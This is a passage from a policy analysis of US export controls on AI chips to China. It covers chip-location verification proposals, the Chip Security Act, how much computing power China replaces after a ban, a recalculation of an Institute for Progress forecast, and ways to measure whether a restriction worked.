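Nobody has built this design. The simulations left out the comparison with phone company records and covered only one chip in an otherwise empty cell, while a real cell might serve thousands. The design also needs new hardware in every chip, so it wouldn't work for chips already sold.

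Other hardware proposals are no closer to use. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) assessed 20 of them. Cloud companies' billing records are usable now, but circuits that count a chip's operations and enforce a limit still need research. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop these circuits, and another four years for enough of the new chips to come into use. If work began now, enough would be in use between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

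### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, part of the defence bill before Congress, would require some form of checking. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026 gives the commerce secretary one year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" for covered chips sent to or moved within foreign countries. The mechanism must, as far as practicable, make it possible to verify reliably whether someone has illegally diverted the chip. If the President signs the bill in December 2026 with that deadline unchanged, the secretary will have until December 2027 to impose the requirement.

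Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the word "mechanism" covers periodic inspections as well as software and hardware, and that the Commerce Department can choose among them. The committee's text also limits the department to techniques that are feasible when the bill becomes law, which would exclude 5G CATS. Signal-delay software and site visits are the most likely choices.

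Rehman, who has no legal background, objects that "periodic" inspections need not be random or at short notice, so a dishonest operator would have time to prepare. The Supermicro case supports this, since Sun and the others allegedly swapped the stickers the night before the inspectors came. The Commerce Department could fix this by requiring unannounced visits in its own rules.

The chip industry has opposed the bill, and its objections concern security, cost and trust.

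The Decoder's *Two face trial for exporting Nvidia AI chips* reported that Nvidia opposes hardware "kill switches", which would let someone disable a chip remotely. A hacker or hostile government that took control of such a switch could shut down hospitals or banks that run on the chips. This is a good argument against any system that can stop a chip, including 5G CATS, but a much weaker one against signal delay, which only requires the chip to sign a number. The software that handles the request could still contain a flaw, so outside experts should be able to inspect it.

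Cost is a weaker objection. Newsroom America reports that, according to MIT Technology Review, Nvidia privately told Representative Bill Foster that the tracking requirements were technically doable. Nvidia already has the software, and each verification server can check many chips. Inspections would cost more because they require people and travel. The largest expense may be following up on chips that fail verification. If 1 per cent of a million chips failed to respond in a given month, someone would have to find out why for 10,000 chips.

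Trust is the most serious concern for sales to China, where the internet regulator cited American tracking proposals when it summoned Nvidia over alleged back doors. Compulsory tracking would give Beijing another reason to refuse the H200, which wouldn't matter to American officials if they want to keep the chip out of China anyway. If they want Nvidia to compete with Huawei there, they could exempt chips licensed for China, since those chips are already known to be in the country. But they would then have no automatic way to notice if a licensed buyer passed the chips on to the Chinese army.

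Customers in Malaysia or Brazil may also dislike having an American company track their equipment, and some may turn to Chinese chips. But they now need a licence to buy advanced chips, and BIS could offer faster approval to those who accept location checks. Most would probably agree. *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026) noted that BIS had not shown how much of the diversion problem licensing would solve. Location data would partly address this complaint by giving BIS a way to measure the effect.

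### Comparing the levers

| Lever | Main cost | When it works | What it catches | What it misses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Screening by sellers | Staff at each seller | Before shipment | Known front companies and implausible orders | Buyers who order through others |
| Licences for transit countries | Delays for honest buyers; BIS reviewers | Before shipment | Buyers who can't explain their orders | Diversion after an approved delivery |
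| Site inspections | Travel and staff time | Weeks or months after delivery | Missing servers | Dummies, if inspectors don't test the chips |
| Signal-delay checks | Software, and following up failures | Within days of a move | Chips that have left the region or gone silent | Rental to Chinese users; chips without the software |
| Mobile-network authorisation | New hardware and a 5G cell at each site | Within hours, but only after years of development | Chips moved from approved sites, which stop working | Rental; every chip already sold |
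| Prosecution | Years of investigators' time | Two and a half to four years after the start | People and companies within reach of US courts | Buyers and organisers who stay abroad |

Only the first two levers can prevent a chip from being diverted, and neither works well against a buyer who lies convincingly. Signal-delay checks are the cheapest way to discover a diversion sooner. On their own, they would mostly add to the leads that BIS can't follow up. They would be much more useful if BIS got the agents it has asked for, or if Nvidia had to stop supplying a customer whose chips had stopped responding until an inspector had tested them.

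When a chip is newly restricted, officials can start with measures that need no new technology. They can collect serial numbers from the seller before the rule takes effect, tell server builders which customers to watch, and make unannounced inspections of the largest recent buyers in transit countries. These measures would not affect Chinese companies that rent chips abroad, though Shepardson and Freifeld report that the defence bill would require the Commerce Department to license remote access.

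## Estimating the net effect on computing power

A restriction stops legal imports that would otherwise have arrived, and buyers then replace some of them. The net effect on a country's computing power is

net loss = legal imports forgone − (extra stock + extra domestic output + extra smuggling + extra rental)

The estimate counts replacement computing power only if a company obtained it because of the restriction. It excludes gains from more efficient software, which let a company do more with its chips without adding computing power.

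A ban can reduce imports by far fewer chips than it covers. In 2025 Washington stopped H20 sales for about four months, from April until BIS began issuing licences in August. At a rate of one million chips a year, that is about 330,000 lost sales. Beijing then kept out most of the H20s that Nvidia could have sold, so a full year's loss can be attributed to the US ban only if the ban also provoked Beijing's policy.

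### A ban on one million H20s

Suppose a ban lasts a year and blocks the sale of a million H20s, about as many as Nvidia sold in China in 2024, all of which Beijing would have allowed in. Measured by total processing performance (TPP), those chips equal about 150,000 H200s (1,000,000 × 2,368 ÷ 15,832). Measured by memory bandwidth, they equal about 830,000 H200s, since the H20 has 4,000 GB/s and the H200 has 4,800 GB/s.

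All the replacement rates in this table are assumptions:

| Replacement | Arithmetic, low | Arithmetic, high | Bandwidth, low | Bandwidth, high |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Extra stock | 6% | 13% | 6% | 13% |
| Extra domestic output | 0% | 80% | 0% | 13% |
| Extra smuggling | 0% | 29% | 0% | 4% |
| Extra rental | 0% | 33% | 0% | 4% |
| Total replaced | 6% | 155% | 6% | 34% |
| Net effect in H200s | Loss of 140,000 | Gain of 80,000 | Loss of 780,000 | Loss of 550,000 |

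The rates for stock and domestic output are the ranges estimated earlier for the H20 ban of 2025. The high rate for smuggling is calculated as if the ban caused all the smuggling the Financial Times documented in the following three months, which Epoch AI converts to about 44,000 H100-equivalents. (H100- and H200-equivalents are interchangeable as measures of arithmetic speed because the two chips are equally fast.) The high rate for rental is calculated as if Chinese companies rented 5 per cent more computing power abroad than the roughly one million H100-equivalents that ChinaTalk estimates.

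When computing power is measured by arithmetic speed, buyers end up with a net gain in the high case, because the H20 is so slow at arithmetic that a modest number of better chips can replace a great many of them. But this gain depends on the unlikely assumption that the ban caused the whole increase in Huawei's output in late 2025. If that increase is left out, buyers replace at most 75 per cent of the computing power they lost.

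Bandwidth is a better measure than TPP for the H20, and by that measure Chinese companies lose at least two-thirds of the supply even in the high case. Such a ban would take away most of what buyers wanted from the chip, but an official who looked only at TPP might conclude that it had backfired.

A middle case might assume that early buying replaced 10 per cent and that the ban caused a quarter of the high figure for each of the other three. The loss is then equivalent to about 80,000 H200s measured by arithmetic, or 710,000 measured by bandwidth. In a second year the stockpile would be gone, but Huawei would have had time to order more parts.

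These losses are hard to detect in national totals because the totals are so uncertain. ChinaTalk estimates that China has access to 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million. The central estimate is made up of about 460,000 legally imported, 452,000 smuggled, 904,000 made in China and just over a million rented abroad. A million H20s come to about 5 per cent of that estimate, or roughly a twentieth of the width of the range.

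A second analyst at ChinaTalk estimated how much computing China's AI companies would need for their known work, and also arrived at about 2.8 million. The two analysts did not compare numbers until they had finished, so the agreement is mildly reassuring. But the second analyst said the estimate involved a good deal of guesswork, and thought the two figures could both be wrong in ways that happened to match.

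Counting in H100-equivalents also leaves out most of what the H20 contributed. ChinaTalk puts total H20 imports at about 1.5 million chips, or 224,000 H100-equivalents. By memory bandwidth, the same chips equal about 1.8 million H100s.

### The Institute for Progress model

In December 2025, just before President Trump allowed H200 sales, the Institute for Progress (IFP) published the most detailed forecast of their effects. It compared the AI computing power that American and Chinese companies would obtain from chips made in 2026 only. It did not count rented chips toward the renter's total.

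Most of the inputs came from IFP's earlier paper, *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025). The unit is the B300-equivalent, the computing power of one B300. IFP assumed that the world's stock of Nvidia chips would grow 2.3-fold in 2026, which implies that Nvidia would produce 4.34 million B300-equivalents. It then divided this figure by 63 per cent, Nvidia's share of TSMC's advanced packaging capacity, to get 6.89 million for all American chip designers. American companies would receive three-quarters of this and customers in partner countries the rest.

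For China, IFP averaged two forecasts of Huawei's output and added 50% for other Chinese designers, for a total of 167,000. American companies would therefore obtain 31 times as much new computing power as China if nobody exported or smuggled any chips.

The December paper replaced this estimate of 31 with a range of 21 to 49. The first version had used TPP, which counts the B300's speed on 4-bit numbers. Measuring at 8 bits lowers the B300's score by a third without changing the scores of Huawei's chips, so Chinese output rises to about 250,000 B300-equivalents and the lead falls to 21. If developers learn to exploit 4-bit arithmetic, about 70 per cent of American computing power triples, and the lead grows to 49.

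IFP then added H200 sales with no limit on quantity. In the smallest scenario, China spends enough to buy 26 per cent of Nvidia's planned output, the same as China's share of Nvidia's revenue before the 2022 controls. A larger scenario uses 45 per cent, because some makers of chipmaking equipment earned well over 40 per cent of their revenue in China while Chinese companies were stockpiling in 2024. The largest extends such purchases to the whole American industry. Since IFP estimated that H200s deliver 70 per cent as much training performance per dollar as B300s, the smallest scenario comes to about 790,000 B300-equivalents, or roughly 2 million H200s.

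The paper gives inconsistent results for these scenarios. Its summary says that unrestricted sales would shrink the American lead to between 6.7 and 1.2 times. The body gives two ranges, 4.0 to 1.3 and 6.7 to 2.1, and describes both as assuming that American companies use 4-bit arithmetic. Recalculating the mildest scenario from the published inputs shows which range is which:

| Computing power from 2026 production, in millions of B300-equivalents | 8-bit | 4-bit |
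| --- | --- | --- |
| American companies | 5.17 | 12.4 |
| China, domestic chips | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| China, smuggled Blackwell chips | 0.28 | 0.83 |
| China, H200s | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| **American lead** | | |
| No smuggling or H200 sales | 21 times | 50 times |
| Smuggling only | 9.8 times | 11.5 times |
| Smuggling and H200 sales | 3.9 times | 6.6 times |

The last row nearly matches the published 4.0 and 6.7, so the range of 4.0 to 1.3 must be for 8-bit arithmetic, and the paper's label is a mistake. The summary joins the top of the 4-bit range to the bottom of the 8-bit one. Its 1.2 differs slightly from the body's 1.3, perhaps because of rounding.

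The table also shows that the headline comparison combines the effects of smuggling and H200 sales. The lead of 21 to 49 times assumes no smuggling, while the H200 scenarios assume that China smuggles 4 per cent of American output, which is more computing power than IFP expected Chinese factories to produce. Much of the drop from 21 or 49 therefore comes from smuggling. H200 sales still have a large effect. With smuggling on both sides of the comparison, they cut the lead from about 10 times to 4 at 8 bits, and from 11.5 to 6.6 at 4 bits.

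These figures also assume that suppliers can make the extra H200s without making fewer chips for anyone else. If they can't, American companies receive fewer chips and the lead shrinks further.

### Forecast demand and actual deliveries

Other forecasts made around the same time assumed similar or smaller sales. McGuire's *China’s AI Chip Deficit* assumed that Nvidia would export 3 million H200s in 2026 and 4.5 million in 2027. His *The Consequences of Exporting Nvidia’s H200 Chips to China*, published by CFR, estimated that the first 3 million would at least triple the computing power China could add in 2026.

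The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, estimated that the cap BIS published in January 2026 would allow at most about 890,000 chips. According to its *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, that many would raise China's processing power by over 250 per cent from its 2026 baseline. This implies a baseline of no more than about 350,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI later estimated Huawei's 2026 output alone at 880,000. By that estimate, the same imports would only double the supply.

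Nvidia's actual licensed Hopper sales up to October 2026 came to at most about 132,000 chips, less than 7 per cent of the number in IFP's mildest scenario, and some of those chips were still in Hong Kong. Adding 132,000 H200s to the table above lowers the 8-bit lead only from 9.8 to 8.9.

IFP's production estimates don't explain the difference. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026, about 40 per cent more than IFP assumed. Its estimate for Huawei alone is also about 40 per cent above IFP's figure for all of China. The ratio therefore stays roughly the same, though counting other Chinese designers would narrow the lead somewhat.

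IFP may have been right about Chinese demand. Its two scenarios for Nvidia imply sales of about 2 million and 3.5 million H200s, and American exporters applied to BIS for permission to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China. That total includes AMD's chips and probably some over-ordering, but it isn't a sign of weak demand.

IFP did not foresee that Beijing would block the H200. It wrote in December that China had "imposed no restrictions" on the chip, which was true until Chinese customs stopped it a month later. In October, IFP had considered Beijing's restrictions on weaker Nvidia chips, but expected them to be brief or limited because China needed the computing power. McGuire called the refusal of the H20 "almost certainly a negotiating tactic".

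IFP also could not have known about the American cap, the conditions that kept most licensed H200s outside the mainland, or Nvidia's halt in November. Its forecast was of what would happen without a cap, so the cap does not show that the forecast was wrong.

The most accurate forecast was cautious. In *Don't Panic Yet Over AI Chip Sales to China*, Phillips-Robins (2025) argued that the number of chips mattered far more than the chip model, and that a big announcement might lead to few exports. He expected Washington to cause most of the delay, though he also saw signs of resistance in Beijing.

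Phillips-Robins added that if sales stayed in the low hundreds of thousands, many of the H200s would replace chips that Chinese developers would otherwise have smuggled or rented. An estimate of the effect of allowing sales therefore has to subtract the chips they replace, just as an estimate for a restriction has to subtract the chips buyers get elsewhere. For example, if a quarter of 132,000 H200s replaced other foreign chips, China would have a net gain of 99,000.

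### Do imports add to China's supply or hold back its chipmakers?

All these calculations depend on how much Chinese companies would produce with and without American competition. IFP and McGuire argue that Chinese factories can't make more chips however many orders they receive, so every imported chip adds to China's total. ITIF argues that each sale Nvidia loses gives its Chinese competitors money, customers and experience, so controls speed their progress.

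#### The case that imports add to supply

The best evidence is Huawei's shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Epoch AI expects 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, but Chinese factories can supply HBM for only about 240,000 of them, and an extra order from Alibaba doesn't increase that supply.

Prices and competition for factories support the same conclusion. Tom's Hardware reports that after DeepSeek optimised its V4 model for Huawei's chips, orders rose and the price of the 950PR went up by about 20 per cent. It also notes that SMIC could give Cambricon more production only by rebalancing its commitments to other important customers, including Huawei.

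Not every Chinese factory is full. SemiAnalysis predicted that SMIC's capacity would soon stop limiting Ascend production. The claim that factories are full is much stronger for memory than for processors, and it will weaken as Chinese memory production grows.

Epoch AI cites forecasts that the memory maker CXMT will increase the wafers it starts for HBM from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 a month in 2028. Even so, Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce only about 1 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2028 if it relies on Chinese memory. By then, Huawei's slower processors will account for much more of the gap.

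Forecasts of Chinese output have been too low before. McGuire's central estimate for 2025 was 400,000 Ascend chips, with 800,000 as a deliberately aggressive case. Epoch AI now estimates the year's output at 800,000, so outsiders can misjudge the limit on production by a factor of two. The higher figure doesn't show that controls sped up Chinese manufacturing, because many of those chips contained foreign processors and memory that Huawei had stockpiled or obtained illegally.

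#### The case that controls speed up Chinese chipmaking

ITIF argues that when Nvidia can't sell in China, Chinese chipmakers face less competition, and customers who would have preferred American products have to help make the alternatives work. It also argues that sales to China would fund American research and keep Chinese developers on Nvidia's CUDA software.

Huawei has gained customers. Tom's Hardware reports that the company expects $12 billion in revenue from AI chips in 2026, about as much as Nvidia earned from the H20 in China in 2024. DeepSeek gave Huawei early access to its V4 model so that engineers could optimise it, but did not offer the same to Nvidia or AMD. TrendForce's *China's Aggressive Push for High-End AI Chip Autonomy* (2026) forecasts that domestic products will take nearly 90 per cent of China's high-end AI chip market in 2026.

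These figures show that Chinese chipmakers are replacing Nvidia, but not that they are making more chips than they otherwise would have. When Nvidia's sales disappear, Huawei's market share rises even if its output stays the same. Revenue is more relevant because it can pay for research and new factories, though it doesn't give chipmakers access to the equipment that the United States and its allies refuse to sell.

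The software argument is stronger. Nvidia improved CUDA partly by working with leading AI companies, and controls push Chinese developers to help Huawei improve its software in the same way, though the effect so far is small. Epoch AI thinks Chinese developers may also be more willing than American ones to share details of their models with a chipmaker.

Better software would also improve chips that are already installed. ChinaTalk puts the combined computing power of Huawei's 910B and 910C chips at about 700,000 H100-equivalents. If better software made them 10 per cent faster in practice (an assumption), China would gain the equivalent of 70,000 H100s without making any more chips. That is nearly half the arithmetic performance of a million H20s.

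IFP replies that it is too late to prevent this. DeepSeek worked with Huawei even while owning Nvidia chips, and Beijing can make other companies do the same. Good software will also be of limited use if Huawei can't make enough chips to run it.

ITIF also notes that Huawei competes by linking many weaker chips into large systems, such as its CloudMatrix of 384 chips. Linking chips helps with jobs that need many of them working together, but it doesn't increase the number of chips. Even with aggressive assumptions about production, McGuire calculates that Huawei could build only about 600 of its planned 8,192-chip systems by 2027, while Nvidia builds nearly 300,000 racks of 72 leading chips each.

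Beijing's policy weakens ITIF's case for allowing sales. If Beijing decides how much of the market Nvidia may have, US approval of sales can do little to reduce Huawei's revenue. Phillips-Robins expects the Chinese government to make customers keep using Huawei's chips and to let foreign chips fill the remaining gap.

Lifting a ban would not remove China's incentive to become self-reliant either. Zongyuan Zoe Liu argues in the CFR article that Washington, by imposing restrictions and then relaxing them, pushed China towards self-reliance and also gave it the chips. The relevant effect of any new restriction is therefore only the extra push it gives to a programme that would continue anyway.

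#### How much faster Chinese production would have to grow

One way to compare the two arguments is to calculate how much extra output a restriction would have to cause to cancel out its own effect. The table uses Epoch AI's estimates of Huawei's output. The 2028 figures assume Huawei uses only Chinese HBM.

| Chips banned each year | Measure | Extra Huawei output needed in 2026 | Extra Huawei output needed in 2028 |
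| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 million H20s | Arithmetic | 17% | 15% |
| 1 million H20s | Bandwidth | 104% | 43% |
| 2 million H200s | Arithmetic | 227% | 200% |
| 2 million H200s | Bandwidth | 249% | 102% |

Banning the H20 could plausibly raise Huawei's output by 15 per cent by 2028, through higher revenue and more certain demand. Banning the sale of 2 million H200s seems unlikely to triple Huawei's output. ITIF's argument is therefore strongest when the restricted chip has low arithmetic performance, and it is weak for a powerful chip that Chinese companies would otherwise receive by the million.

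The comparison is slightly unfair to ITIF, because a new factory keeps producing for years after a ban ends. Epoch AI calculates that, under very optimistic assumptions about memory, Huawei could produce 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. At that scale, a 1 per cent increase in output would match the arithmetic performance of a year's H20s. But denying chips in 2026 has its effect four years earlier, when Chinese developers' shortage is most severe.

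On balance, the evidence suggests that imports add to supply in 2026 and 2027. The effect after 2027 is much less certain, and better software could make it large.

### Measuring the result afterwards

China's share of the world's AI computing power is the most direct measure of a restriction's success, but published figures differ by a factor of five:

| Estimate | China's share | What it counts |
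| --- | --- | --- |
| Epoch AI | Just over 5% at the end of 2025 | Leading chips owned by Chinese companies, without smuggled ones |
| ChinaTalk | About 14% | Legal, smuggled, domestic and rented chips |
| Pilz and colleagues | 15% in March 2025 | AI supercomputers, from a sample of 10 to 20% of world capacity |
| ITIF | About 25% | Data-centre capacity in general |

Epoch AI reports that China's share of computing power has fallen over time, as supporters of controls would hope. This trend is useful only if the share is defined the same way throughout, and the share also falls when American companies spend more. According to McGuire, American cloud companies were investing seven times as much in AI data centres as their Chinese competitors. He attributes most of that gap to China's lack of chips, though the two groups also differ in revenue and access to capital.

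The effect of an H20 ban is particularly hard to detect in the share, because a million H20s amount to less than 1 per cent of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents in the world at the end of 2025. An analyst would need a separate series for memory bandwidth, which none of these sources provides.

Many people judge the controls by the gap between Chinese and American models, usually the number of months a Chinese developer takes to match an American result. A rough calculation shows how little one restriction would change it. McGuire reports that the computing power used to train leading models has grown about 4.2-fold a year. If a developer's progress depended only on computing power, losing some of it would cause a delay of

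delay in months = 12 × ln(power before ÷ power after) ÷ ln(4.2)

Losing half of China's total computing power would delay its AI developers by about six months. Losing a million H20s, which works out to 5 per cent of that total, would delay them by about two weeks, and developers don't time their releases that precisely.

The gap also depends on many things besides chips. It can shrink because Chinese engineers find a more efficient method, train their models on American models' answers or rent chips abroad, or because an American company delays a release. The size of the gap is therefore weak evidence of whether the controls have worked, since it might have been larger or smaller without them.

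A shortage of chips used mainly for inference should show up more clearly in AI services than in new models, as higher prices, limits on use or slower answers. But prices can fall even during a shortage, because companies cut them to win customers and more efficient models make each answer cheaper to produce.

Developers' statements about shortages are also useful evidence, especially when the admission is embarrassing. According to McGuire, DeepSeek repeatedly named computing power as its main constraint, including in a technical paper of December 2025. This is good evidence that controls as a whole have had an effect, but it doesn't show how much of that effect came from the H20 ban rather than the limits on stronger chips, the controls on memory and chipmaking equipment, or Beijing's own import restrictions.

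The number of Chinese chips produced each year would help test ITIF's argument that controls help Chinese chipmakers. Faster growth after a restriction would fit that argument, but it would also fit a factory expansion that began years earlier or the use of stockpiled foreign parts.

None of these measures isolates the effect, because nobody can observe the same year without the restriction. Officials can improve the estimate by publishing a forecast of imports, domestic output, smuggling and rental before they act. They could also compare companies that relied heavily on the banned chip with similar companies that did not. That comparison could understate the effect, because companies that can no longer buy H20s may outbid the others for Huawei's chips, leaving both groups short of computing power.
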